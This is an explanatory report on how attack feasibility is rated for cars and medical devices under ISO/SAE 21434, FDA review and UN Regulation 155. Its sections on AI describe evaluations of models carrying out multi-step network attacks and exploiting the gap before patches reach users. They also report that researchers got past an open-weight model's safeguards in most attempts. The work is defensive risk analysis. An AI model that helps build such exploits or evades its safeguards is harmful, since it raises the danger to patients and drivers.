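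Breier and Hou applied the rules to a made-up gateway, the unit that passes messages between a car's internal networks. The gateway keeps the keys for safety-related messages in a security module, and each car has its own keys. The supplier has an evaluation of the module's resistance to power analysis, so the attack gets 27 points and a very low rating. With a severe impact, that gives a risk value of 2. Without the evaluation, the same attack would get 8 points, a high rating and a risk value of 5.

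The chip is the same in both ratings. Under this rule, a high rating can mean either that the attack is easy or that nobody has checked, and readers have to look at the evidence column to find out which. That makes the rating less useful as an estimate of feasibility, but the rule does require a company that wants a lower rating to justify it. The FDA similarly lets device makers either assume the worst case or justify a milder one.

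Each of the gateway's seven physical attack paths has a risk value of 1 or 2, whether rated by attack vector alone or with the CVSS formula. A company with the usual threshold would have left all of them untreated, including an open debug port that could expose a secret shared by every car of the type. Breier and Hou's rules led to countermeasures or tests for five of the paths. The supplier's evaluation addressed the sixth, and Breier and Hou excluded the seventh, an attack on the interior lights.

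Designers can sometimes avoid expensive testing under these rules by changing the design. In the example, the shared secret was exposed to three of the five attacks, and showing that it could withstand the two harder ones would have taken two separate evaluations. The designers instead removed the secret by switching to a form of authentication in which the car holds only a public key.

### When an easier attack makes a harder one irrelevant

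Breier and Hou's test for irrelevant paths compares two attacks factor by factor and by the damage they can do. An easier path, such as an open debug port, makes a harder one irrelevant only until the manufacturer closes it. Some easier paths stay open, as with the interior lights. Anyone who can reach the lighting module to attack its chip can also reach the wire beside it and send ordinary lighting commands, which the module carries out without authentication. The company has accepted that risk because the impact is only moderate. An attack on the chip adds nothing to that risk, so the company can leave it out and record why.

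This argument is stricter than saying that a physical attacker could do anything anyway, because it fails if the harder attack can do more damage. For example, if the lighting module held a key shared with other cars, attacking the wire would no longer be equivalent to attacking the module.

Analysts can apply the test before they assign any points, because it uses only the order of the levels. Two companies with different point tables would reach the same answer as long as they agreed which level each attack belongs to. This is useful when published accounts of the standard's points differ.

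Breier and Hou have not tested their rules on a risk assessment for a production vehicle. The gateway is a representative design, and its impact ratings and evidence are assumptions. The ten published attacks involved real components, and the rules would have required evidence for all of them if each had an impact rating of at least major. But all ten attacks succeeded, so the comparison cannot show how often the rules would require tests on chips that would have resisted attack. Breier and Hou also have not measured whether two teams using the rules agree more often than two teams without them, although disagreement between teams was the original complaint.

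### Simulated motorways and social media posts

Kamtam and colleagues want to replace expert opinion about the window of opportunity with a simulation. Suppose (with invented figures) that an attacker must be within 50 metres of a car to attack it over Bluetooth. An attacker who overtakes the car while driving 10 km/h faster has 36 seconds, but has less than two seconds if the cars pass in opposite directions at 110 km/h each. An analyst might rate both windows "easy" because both give remote access for a limited time, even though few attacks would work in two seconds.

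The WOLVES framework combines prior information with data from simulated traffic to estimate the probability that an attack on a given technology succeeds. Its case study simulates one attacker and one target connected by Bluetooth on two UK motorways. Feasibility ratings were meant to avoid this kind of probability, but the simulation assumes that an attacker is already present. It can help estimate how long a willing attacker would have, but not how many drivers would be willing to attack.

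The PSP framework is meant to measure demand for attacks. Oberti and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Torino and the engineering company PUNCH Softronix, focus mainly on tampering that the owner wants, such as reprogramming an engine or disabling its exhaust filter. Their software searches Twitter for posts with hashtags such as #dpfdelete and #chiptuning, scores each kind of attack by views, interactions and popularity, and uses the scores to adjust the ratings for the four attack vectors. The framework keeps the standard's ratings for attacks without the owner's consent.

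When Oberti and colleagues applied this to engine reprogramming, the physical attack moved up from the bottom of the scale. When they limited the search to recent posts, a local attack through the diagnostic port rated higher than the physical one. They interpret this as a real change in how tuners work, and an industry report supports that interpretation. The result also shows that the choice of dates can change the rating.

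The framework includes a second measure, based on money. In an example about excavators in Europe, the software estimates that 1,406 owners a year might buy a device that defeats the exhaust filter, at €360 each, which makes a market of about €506,000. Each device costs €50 to make and install, leaving €310, and three sellers share the market. One seller can therefore recover a development cost of up to

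1,406 × €310 / 3 ≈ €145,000

Oberti and colleagues conclude that the filter's protection should withstand an investment of that size. This gives a design team a more concrete target than "low feasibility". But the figure is what an attacker could afford to spend, and the team still has to estimate what breaking the protection would cost. The business is attractive at a cost of €20,000 but probably not at €500,000.

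Both measures take account of the attacker's motive, which the Annex G methods leave out, apart from whatever the CVSS weights imply. This is workable for tampering, because there are prices, sales figures and customers who talk openly about what they have bought, but it would work badly for car theft or sabotage. Popularity is also a poor guide to how easy an attack is, since a simple attack can attract no interest. Oberti and colleagues describe the software as a preliminary proof of concept and acknowledge that attackers could distort the results with fake posts. They used data about real machines but did not test the ratings against attacks on those machines.

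### The case for the standard

The methods and values in Annex G are examples, and a company may use others. Oberti and colleagues therefore treat the annex as stricter than it is when they complain that its fixed weights prevent companies from adapting the model. Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies' work against the standard, consider it obvious that the three methods would hardly ever give the same values, and do not regard this as a fault. They also expect experts to enter different scores whatever the method, and say that a numerical counting system cannot remove that uncertainty.

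A company can also reasonably argue that it needs consistency within its own products more than agreement with its competitors. It uses its ratings to decide which weakness to fix first and to check whether this year's control unit is better protected than the last. If the same team uses the same method and reference scores throughout, it can make those comparisons even if a competitor would rate an attack "high" that it rates "medium".

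That argument works when one method rates every attack more harshly than another, but it doesn't justify using the two simpler methods for physical attacks. A company that applies them consistently will still rate both the open debug port and the tested chip as very low, so it can't use the ratings to compare its own products.

A supplier may sell the same control unit to several manufacturers that each use their own rating method, and each manufacturer has to combine the supplier's ratings with its own. Röttgermann and colleagues warn that a company cannot simply dismiss the example methods as recommendations and do something else, because they should count as the state of the art. A company therefore needs a reason to depart from them, but it probably won't have to justify copying the attack vector table.

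Manufacturers that use the same method can still rate the same system differently. *A Comparative Analysis of UNECE WP.29 R155 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) describes a hypothetical case in which two manufacturers assess the same tyre-pressure system with the same scoring method, which is not one of the three in Annex G. The first considers false and altered messages and finds a minor risk. The second also considers eavesdropping, finds a major risk and adds further protection. Both comply with the standard, which sets no threshold for action and lets each company decide which attacks to rate.

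## How ratings go out of date, and what AI tools change

Even a rating that every analyst agreed on would go out of date, because attack potential depends on what people know and can buy when the analyst scores the attack. Attacks become more feasible as tools get cheaper, specifications leak and researchers publish their methods. Publication alone raised the feasibility rating of Breier and Hou's electromagnetic attack from very low to high. Feasibility rarely falls unless the manufacturer changes the product.

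### The FDA's premise of rising exploitability

In its advice on new medical devices, the FDA says that a vulnerability found in security testing is likely to become more exploitable over the device's life. For example, it says that if a penetration tester manages to exploit a weakness, attackers will probably become better able to exploit it too.

The agency does not explain why, but one reason is that a device can become easier to attack over time. A tester hired by the maker of the example pump may have the design documents, several spare pumps and a month of paid time. Few attackers have all of that when the pump goes on sale. Ten years later, hospitals have sold old pumps second-hand and someone may have described the weakness at a conference. So a manufacturer can't dismiss a tester's success just because the tester had unusual resources.

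Software support also ends. The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether each component's supplier still maintains it and when support will end, and to plan how they would update or replace it. It suggests that they consider acquiring the source code if the supplier stops supporting a component before the device's support ends. Without such a plan, a hospital could use a pump for years with a component that nobody patches, while researchers keep finding flaws in it.

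The premise applies only while the vulnerability stays in the device, since a patch can remove it. The FDA also doesn't say how quickly exploitability rises, so a manufacturer can't tell from the guidance whether a "medium" rating will become "high" in one year or in ten.

### How soon attackers use a published vulnerability

Security companies have measured how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities in software and network equipment in general. Google's threat analysts count the days from a patch's release to the first exploitation. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch was released.

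The mean can be −7 days even if attackers exploit most vulnerabilities after the patch. For example, it would be −7 days if they exploited ten vulnerabilities five days after the patch and an eleventh 127 days before it.

The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog. In 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. CISA may list a vulnerability after the first attack, so the time from publication to first attack is probably shorter. Rapid7 also found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed vulnerabilities with CVSS scores of 7 or more in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

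Both measures leave out vulnerabilities that nobody exploited. They also measure calendar time rather than effort. An attack that comes five days after publication took at most five days to develop, unless the attacker knew of the flaw earlier. If the attack comes after a year, the exploit may have been difficult, or nobody may have been interested.

Under the FDA's 2016 conditions, a manufacturer has 60 days to distribute a fix for an uncontrolled risk. If a pump contains one of the commercial components in CISA's catalogue, attackers may have a working exploit for most of that time. An analyst should therefore rescore an attack as soon as the vulnerability is public, rather than wait for the next scheduled review.

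Rapid7 attributes the acceleration partly to AI. AI probably doesn't explain most of the fall in Google's figures, because the mean had already reached −1 day in 2024. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which announced the model in April 2026.

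### What AI does to time and expertise

Evaluators have begun to measure AI models in terms similar to those used to rate attack potential. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its test tasks by the experience a person would normally need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, uses 70 of these tasks. A technically minded beginner can usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 require more than ten years of experience in the field.

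AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. One has about 20 machines and involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, stalled at around step 11. A full-length attempt cost about $46, compared with $85 for the Claude models in the comparison. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already shown some of the largest gains in ability since AISI began testing in 2023.

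Twenty hours is two or three working days, which scores 1 point for time under Annex G. A model that did the same work in an afternoon would lower the score by only that point. The drop is much larger for an attack that takes an expert more than a month, because cutting it to four weeks lowers the time score from 17 points to 4. The expertise score can also fall, by 3 points if a model lets a proficient attacker do an expert's work and by 6 if it lets a layman do it.

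The simulated networks have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. This probably matters less for a bedside pump or a parked car than for a bank, since fewer people monitor them. Skill with ordinary software and company networks may not transfer fully to a vehicle's control unit, which is a more serious limitation.

Models have also become very good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu reported that its new model, GLM-5.3, had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of these vulnerabilities were about 40 years old. Analysts now have less reason to consider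 a component hard to break because nobody has broken it in decades.

A patch can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The AI model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Medical and vehicle software could be more exposed, because a manufacturer that uses an open-source component has to test and distribute each fix after the component's developers publish it. The manufacturer's own code is harder to study this way if it is not public.

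Models still fail often. The security firm Irregular put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. But an attacker who can try many times may need only one success.

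### How soon everyone has the same help

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how people use their models, ban users, and withdraw a model. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can do none of this after releasing it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Their study came from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two earlier open-weight models.

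Analysts therefore need to know how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares one open-weight model with closed models. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of cyber ability, and in October 2026 it put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

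| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Reported lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, individual tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

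These figures are closer than they look, because AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, whereas Epoch AI counts back from October to the spring. GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when counted from release to release. AISI says the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025 and is uncertain how it will change. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores in the index are based on only a few tests.

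All of these lags are short compared with the life of a car or an infusion pump. If a manufacturer's testers can exploit a weakness only with the newest closed model, and the lag stays as it is, attackers will have comparable help without restrictions within a year. This gives a rough timetable for the FDA's penetration tester example, at least for software weaknesses.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", as Uren (2026) reports. It is less clear how much attackers are using AI's new abilities. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) saw little evidence in September that they routinely used AI to create exploits for unknown flaws, and guessed that old vulnerabilities still worked well enough for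 them. In *The Epoch Brief* in early October, Stewart (2026) highlighted Epoch AI data that appear to show no rise in cyber incidents since the release of Claude Fable 5.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, called "Black October", followed later that month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. But disclosures are not attacks, and many come from defenders. The effort an attack takes can also fall well before the number of attacks rises.

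### The mobile-network unit with AI help

In the earlier example, an expert needed three weeks to plant false braking commands through a car's mobile-network unit. Suppose AI help cuts this to one week and lets a proficient attacker do the expert's work. These changes are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for such a unit.

| | Without AI | With AI help (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
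| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **18** | **12** |
| Attack feasibility | Medium | High |
| Risk value (major impact) | 3 | 4 |

The rating changes only if AI saves both time and skill. Either change alone gives a total of 15, which is still medium.

A company that acts on risk values of 3 or more would already have this attack on its list, so the new rating only makes it more urgent. The change matters more for attacks the company had accepted. If the original attack had totalled 20 points, with a risk value of 2, the same AI help would lower the total to 14 points, which is a medium rating, and raise the risk value to 3. If the original work had taken five weeks, the total would have been 31 and the risk value 1. Cutting that to a week, again with a proficient attacker, would give the same 12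 points as in the table and a risk value of 4. A company that reviews only its higher risks would miss this increase.

The simpler methods give the same ratings as before. The exploitability value E is still 2.22, and the attack vector is still "network". These ratings go out of date more slowly only because the methods never included the kinds of effort that AI reduces. HEAVENS 2.0 omits time but includes expertise. Its result would rise from 7/12 to 8/12, which would move the feasibility from low to medium and the risk value from 3 to 4.

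Analysts also have to decide how to score the expertise of an attacker who uses an AI model. The levels in Annex G describe people, from layman to multiple experts, and an attacker with a capable model fits none of them neatly. One reasonable approach is to treat a model that anyone can download as standard equipment worth 0 points, like a laptop, and then score the skill the attacker would still need. That may still be "expert" if the attacker has to recognise when the model is wrong. The company should record which tools it assumed and on what date, so that a later analyst knows when the score needs review.

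### What AI changes less

AI does not give an attacker physical access to a car. Breier and Hou give 21 points to an electromagnetic attack on a control unit by someone who follows published instructions but has no right to the car. Of these, 10 are for the window of opportunity and 4 are for equipment. Even if AI removed all need for time and skill, 14 points would remain and the feasibility would be medium. For the mobile-network unit, access and equipment contribute only 5 points, so AI could remove most of the protection.

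Knowledge of the target falls somewhere in between. A model can help an attacker work out how software functions, which may make up for a missing specification. It helps less if the attacker needs a document that only a few people have.

A manufacturer that wants its ratings to last should rely more on obstacles that AI does not remove. Giving each pump its own key in a tamper-resistant chip forces an attacker to get hold of every pump in turn. A secret command format protects the pump only until a person or an AI model works it out. The pump's confirmation button is less certain to remain an obstacle, because an attacker might trick the nurse into pressing it. Sanabria notes that attackers already use AI to write better phishing messages.

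### Letting language models produce the ratings

Manufacturers can also use AI to do the rating. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, describe DefenseWeaver, a system in which language models carry out much of a threat analysis and risk assessment:

1. An engineer enters a description of the components, including their software versions and connections, and specifies the threat.
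2. One model proposes ways to attack each component. A second joins them into an attack tree and sends back any parts that do not fit together.
3. A third model scores every step on the five factors of attack potential, with a short explanation for each score.
4. The system takes the highest value of each factor along a path, as Dantas and colleagues do, and gives the threat the rating of its easiest path.

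Before the third model scores a step, the system gives it similar attacks from a library of about 5,000 expert ratings. Engineers can correct the results, and their corrections go into the library. The system runs on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Xiaomi and the supplier UAES have used it in their work, and it has produced more than 8,200 attack trees.

Yang and colleagues tried it on components from four cars and had penetration testers attempt the attack paths rated medium or higher. They report 11 confirmed paths. In two of these cases, however, they say the testers connected to a debug port but could not read the firmware because it was protected, so nine would be a fairer count.

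DefenseWeaver picked up differences between similar cars. Two of the four cars had the same layout and faced the same threat, an attack that disables the door controls. One had an outdated encryption library, while the other had a newer version but an exposed debugging connection. DefenseWeaver found a different route into each and rated the first medium and the second high. In a later comparison, human experts sometimes treated the two cars as too similar and missed the exposed connection.

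For that comparison, seven security professionals scored attack trees from DefenseWeaver and from each other on a scale of 1 to 4. DefenseWeaver's trees averaged 2.73 for novelty, compared with 1.33 for the experts' trees, and 3.71 for how well they matched the actual components, compared with 2.58. The two sets scored almost the same on logic and on avoiding repetition. On average, DefenseWeaver took 26 seconds per case and the experts took 36 minutes.

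None of this shows that the ratings are accurate. The reviewers judged the attack trees, not the feasibility scores. The penetration testers did not try paths with low or very low ratings, so nobody checked whether those attacks were hard. That is a large gap, because in one example the system gave 56 of 101 threats to a vehicle network a low or very low rating.

Speed still helps when ratings go out of date, because a company could rerun the whole analysis whenever a supplier changes a component or someone publishes a new vulnerability. Few companies have the resources to do that by hand. But DefenseWeaver bases its scores partly on earlier ones, and the experts behind the original library scored attackers who did not have the AI tools of 2026. Until someone revises those entries, the system may keep giving the mobile-network attack 4 points for time and 6 for expertise.

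## How regulators check the ratings

Manufacturers rate their own products, and a lower rating usually means less work for them, so the low ratings most need an outside check. The FDA checks documents before a device goes on sale. National authorities that approve vehicles check documents and also test a vehicle, but they concentrate on the risks that the manufacturer has rated high.

### What an FDA reviewer can question

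A reviewer of the example pump receives the scores before and after mitigation, the scoring method, the acceptance criteria, the threat model and the test reports. The FDA asks how independent and expert the penetration testers were, what they covered, how long they spent, which methods they used and what they found. If an outside firm did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report. The manufacturer should also explain any finding it has decided not to fix.

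These details help the reviewer judge how far to trust a low rating. Suppose the pump's maker rates an attack on the authentication as low because testers failed to get past it. The rating is much better supported if outside specialists tried for a month than if a colleague of the developers tried for two days.

Reviewers can also question the method. In the FDA's 2023 webinar, a participant described a recent "deficiency", the agency's word for a request for information it needs before it can decide. The reviewer had asked the company to justify using STRIDE, a scheme that sorts threats into six kinds, and NIST's guide to risk assessment. The participant asked whether it was enough to point out that the FDA's own guidance lists the NIST guide. Matthew Hazelett, the FDA policy analyst, said the company should explain why the method suits its device, because every method has weaknesses and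 many need adapting.

Hazelett was also wary of CVSS scores for new devices. He said CVSS is meant for setting priorities, not for deciding which risks to accept. A company can use it to decide which of two flaws to fix first, but can't tell from a score of 5.1 whether a pump is safe enough to sell. Some manufacturers adapt the scoring to get around this. Hazelett expected version 4.0, which had come out the day before, to have the same problem.

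FDA's *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022) instructs reviewers to request only the minimum needed to settle the issue. A supervisor reviews each deficiency letter before it goes out. Each deficiency should state what the company submitted, what is wrong with it, why that matters for the decision, and what the company should provide.

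In an invented example, a reviewer of the pump writes that the company rated false commands as low after mitigation, but that its penetration testers examined only the wireless link and not the service port. Someone who sent commands through the port could give a patient a fatal overdose, so the reviewer asks the company to test the port or explain why the rating holds without a test.

A letter that raises a major issue normally puts the application on hold. The company can supply the data, offer other evidence, argue that the issue has no bearing on the decision, or change the product. None of the FDA's sample deficiencies is about cybersecurity, but one has the same structure as the pump example. A company had tested its bone cement only in healthy bone but also wanted to sell it for osteoporotic bone, where leaks are more likely. It responded by dropping the osteoporotic use. The pump's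 maker could similarly remove the service port.

Section 524B has made it easier for reviewers to object. Chris Reed of the device maker Medtronic told a conference panel that the FDA used to have to tie every cybersecurity concern to safety and effectiveness, which was often difficult. He said the agency "can now just say you have bad cybersecurity" (Craven, 2025, *MedCon*).

### What the letters object to

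The FDA does not publish its deficiency letters, so most of the evidence comes from companies that received them and from their consultants. In *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies*, Espinosa counted the objections in more than 30 letters that the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber had handled by August 2026. Reviewers found fault with the cybersecurity risk assessment in 60 percent of the letters. The company had usually submitted an assessment, but its method had gaps. Some companies did not define their exploitability levels or set acceptance criteria. Some described the harm as an effect on the system instead of on the patient, and others did not give the risk levels both before and after mitigation.

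In 30 percent of the letters, reviewers objected that the company had rated likelihood instead of exploitability. They seem to object to reasons for a low score that have little to do with what an attacker can do, and probably not to the word "likelihood" itself. Hazelett said in the FDA's webinar that exploitability and probability are both ways of measuring likelihood. According to Espinosa, reviewers challenged companies that had cited trained staff and controlled clinical settings as protective measures. Smiths Medical defended its syringe pump in a similar way.

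Reviewers also challenged enclosures and screws, although an attack that needs physical contact would rate very low under two of the three vehicle methods.

Espinosa says that rating attacks by likelihood is the hardest error to undo. That is plausible, because a company that has built its risk matrix on probabilities has to define new levels and score every risk again.

The percentages are rough, since thirty percent of about 30 letters is only about nine. All the letters went to clients of one firm, which sells help with these problems, and Espinosa acknowledges that the sample may not represent all applications. *Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from CDRH FDA Software Reviewers* (2025), an earlier slide deck from the same firm, Blue Goat Cyber, lists risk management "NOT tied to exploitability" among the top five deficiencies, but it is hardly independent confirmation. The FDA's statements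 are better evidence that reviewers want exploitability, though they don't show how often companies fail to provide it.

### Mismatched documents and wrong ratings

According to Craven, Axel Wirth of the security company MedCrypt told the same panel as Reed that the most common fault is documents that do not match. For example, a threat model may leave out a connection that appears in the architecture diagram, or a test report may not trace back to the risks it should cover. Reviewers can find such faults without knowing how hard the attack is.

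Judging the difficulty of an attack takes more expertise. Wirth warned companies not to assume that every reviewer is a cybersecurity expert, and said that a reviewer's checklist may not cover what is particular about a device. He was encouraging companies to contest mistaken objections, but a reviewer without the expertise could also accept a mistaken rating.

Reed said that Medtronic now gives reviewers a table showing where to find each item on their template, and that deficiencies have become the exception. The drop in deficiencies is weak evidence that the ratings are right, because a clear table would reduce objections even if the ratings had not changed.

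The manufacturer's risk assessment also affects how much the reviewer sees, because the FDA expects more documentation when that assessment finds a greater cybersecurity risk. A simple thermometer with no connections needs only a short description of its security design, while one that controls a treatment needs much more. A company that underestimates a risk may therefore submit less of the material that would expose the mistake.

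Reviewers do not always accept this reasoning. Espinosa describes a case in which a company argued on the basis of risk that its wireless, cloud-connected device needed no penetration test, and the reviewer rejected the argument. In another, the reviewer picked up an unaddressed finding that the manufacturer's own report had rated medium.

### Two approvals for a vehicle

FDA reviewers look mainly at the results of a company's security work. When they review a 510(k) application, which asks whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, they do not judge whether the company complies with the agency's quality-management rules. For vehicles, the authority also examines the company's processes.

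Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, which includes its processes for finding, rating and treating risks. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for type approval for each type of vehicle, and UNECE requires the national authority to do two things. (A technical service, an organisation that carries out tests for the authority, can do them instead.)

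The authority has to check the manufacturer's documents, including the risk assessment, the design information behind it, the protective measures and the test results. It also has to test a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented.

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer:

- did not consider every threat on the list in Annex 5 of the regulation
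- did not protect the vehicle against the risks in its own assessment, or chose measures out of proportion to them
- did not test its security measures sufficiently before applying
- did not supply enough information for the authority to assess the vehicle

UNECE defines risk assessment as identifying risks, determining their level and comparing them with criteria, but it sets no scale, formula or threshold for rating risks. A manufacturer that rates by attack vector alone can therefore satisfy the same rule as one that uses attack potential.

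The list of threats limits what a manufacturer can leave out. It includes debug ports that developers forgot to remove, devices plugged into the diagnostic port, and the extraction of cryptographic keys. A manufacturer with an open debug port therefore has to consider it, but may then rate the attack as very low and do nothing about the port.

### How a low rating makes a test less likely

The authority cannot test everything, so it tests a sample. UNECE tells it to focus on risks "assessed as high during the risk assessment", though not exclusively. This uses limited time well if the ratings are right, because a missing protection does the most damage where the risk is high. But if a manufacturer has rated a risk too low, the authority is less likely to test it and find the mistake.

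Suppose (with invented figures) that a manufacturer lists 60 risks and rates 10 of them high. The authority has time for eight tests and picks six at random from the high risks and two from the other 50. Each high risk then has a 60 percent chance of being tested, and each of the others has a 4 percent chance. If the manufacturer moves one risk out of the high group, the authority is about 15 times less likely to test it, whether or not the underestimate is deliberate.

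The choice of rating method can also affect what an authority tests. In the example of the false braking commands, the attack through the diagnostic port had a risk value of 4 under the attack potential method but only 1 under the other two. An authority that follows the manufacturer's ratings would probably test the port if the value were 4 but not if it were 1.

The tests are also limited by their purpose, which is to verify the measures that the manufacturer has documented. If the manufacturer accepted a risk because its rating was low, there may be no measure to verify. For example, if the manufacturer decided to leave a port open, an inspector would find that the open port matches the documents.

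An authority can still test risks that were rated low, because the sample is not limited to high risks. It would need to read the assessment sceptically, for instance by looking for low ratings unsupported by test results, and then test some of those. Breier and Hou's no-credit rule would reduce the number of such ratings.

### How Italy assesses a risk assessment

Italy's transport ministry published its criteria in *UN Regulation No. 155: Methods and criteria* (2022), which follows the interpretation that countries agreed at the UN. The ministry audits the manufacturer's processes for the certificate, and a technical service assesses each vehicle type.

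In the audit, the ministry considers how the manufacturer rates risks. A requirement counts as unfulfilled if any one of several warning signs is present. Among them are:

- The manufacturer assesses risks only once, or has no clear assumptions.
- It looks at each system in isolation.
- It takes measures from a catalogue without considering what they contribute to the vehicle's security.
- It takes a supplier's claims at face value.
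- It assumes that its security works because no problems have come to light so far.

These are good reasons to distrust a rating. The last two would apply to a company that called a chip secure because the supplier said so, or because nobody had yet broken it. The point about catalogues means a manufacturer cannot simply tick off the UN's lists of threats and measures.

The manufacturer must also show that its way of categorising risks is effective and repeatable. This is hard because analysts often disagree about the window of opportunity or even the attack vector. A company could show repeatability by having two teams rate the same attacks separately, but the ministry does not ask for this.

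The ministry also doesn't favour a particular kind of rating. It suggests that manufacturers determine the "feasibility/likelihood" of every attack path, as if the two were interchangeable. An Italian assessor therefore has no obvious basis for objecting to likelihood ratings as FDA reviewers do. The manufacturer also decides how much risk is acceptable, since the ministry asks only that the remaining risk stay within the company's stated tolerance.

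### Scores, days and repeated tests

For type approval, the technical service gives a score of 0, 1 or 2 to each of eight requirements, including the risk assessment. The vehicle passes if no score is 0 and the average is at least 1.7.

A vehicle that scores 1 out of 2 on two of the eight requirements and full marks on the rest averages 1.75 and passes, but a third score of 1 lowers the average to 1.63 and the vehicle fails. A vehicle can therefore pass with a 1 for its risk assessment if it loses no more than one point elsewhere. The ministry does not define what earns a 1, so two assessors could reasonably differ on whether a thinly justified rating deserves a 1 or a 2.

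The ministry allows at most three days for the documents, three for the on-site assessment and two for vehicle tests. The team can be as small as two people. Its cybersecurity expert needs an engineering or architecture degree, five years in a technical service and at least 40 hours of training on the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434. Outside experts normally help with the tests.

The technical service can show that an attack is easy by carrying it out within two days, but failing in that time doesn't show that the attack is hard. Breier and Hou's electromagnetic attack might take up to a week even with published instructions, so the chip could still deserve a high feasibility rating after a failed two-day attempt.

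The tests are also mostly repeats. The ministry tells the technical service to decide which physical tests to repeat, based on the risk analysis and the tests already run by the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory. Repeating a test can reveal a false or careless report. But if the manufacturer never tested an attack because it rated the feasibility as very low, there is no test to repeat, and the assessor would have to notice the gap and request a new one. The UN's list of threats, which the ministry tells assessors to pay particular attention to, could help them notice such gaps.

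### Sharing criteria between countries

The countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets approval in one can sell the vehicle in the others. If one authority were easier to satisfy, manufacturers would have a reason to apply there.

To limit such differences, UNECE requires authorities to share their criteria. An authority must upload its methods to a common database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. The methods must be detailed enough to show the minimum performance the authority expects for each requirement. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the authority cannot take their comments into account, the two sides discuss them and a UN working party has to agree on a common interpretation, which every authority must follow. Authorities also upload each approval and its supporting documents within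 14 days, so others can study the decision and dispute it.

This procedure reveals differences but does not supply a common scale. Two authorities could both require a "repeatable" method and then approve the same open debug port, rated very low in one country and high in the other. *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (Hellstern, Langhanki and colleagues, 2024) finds no uniform criteria for judging whether a product's security is sufficient, although international recognition implies that there should be. It attributes this to the risk-based approach of ISO/SAE 21434, which leaves the manufacturer to decide what each risk requires.

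### How much resistance is enough

Hellstern and colleagues draw on the Common Criteria, which sets the total score a smart card must reach, whoever makes it, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 requires no particular total.

A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is intended to fill part of this gap with two kinds of target. The first is the cybersecurity assurance level, which ISO/SAE 21434 already describes. The second is target attack feasibility, which sets how hard an attack must be once the protections are in place. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, with less agreement than a full standard needs.

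Suppose a carmaker requires that the feasibility of planting false braking commands through the mobile-network unit be "low" at most. With the points from Annex G, the attack must then total at least 20. It totals 18, so the unit falls two points short. The assurance level would determine what evidence the supplier needs to show that it has made up those two points, for example whether its own engineers may do the testing or an independent tester must.

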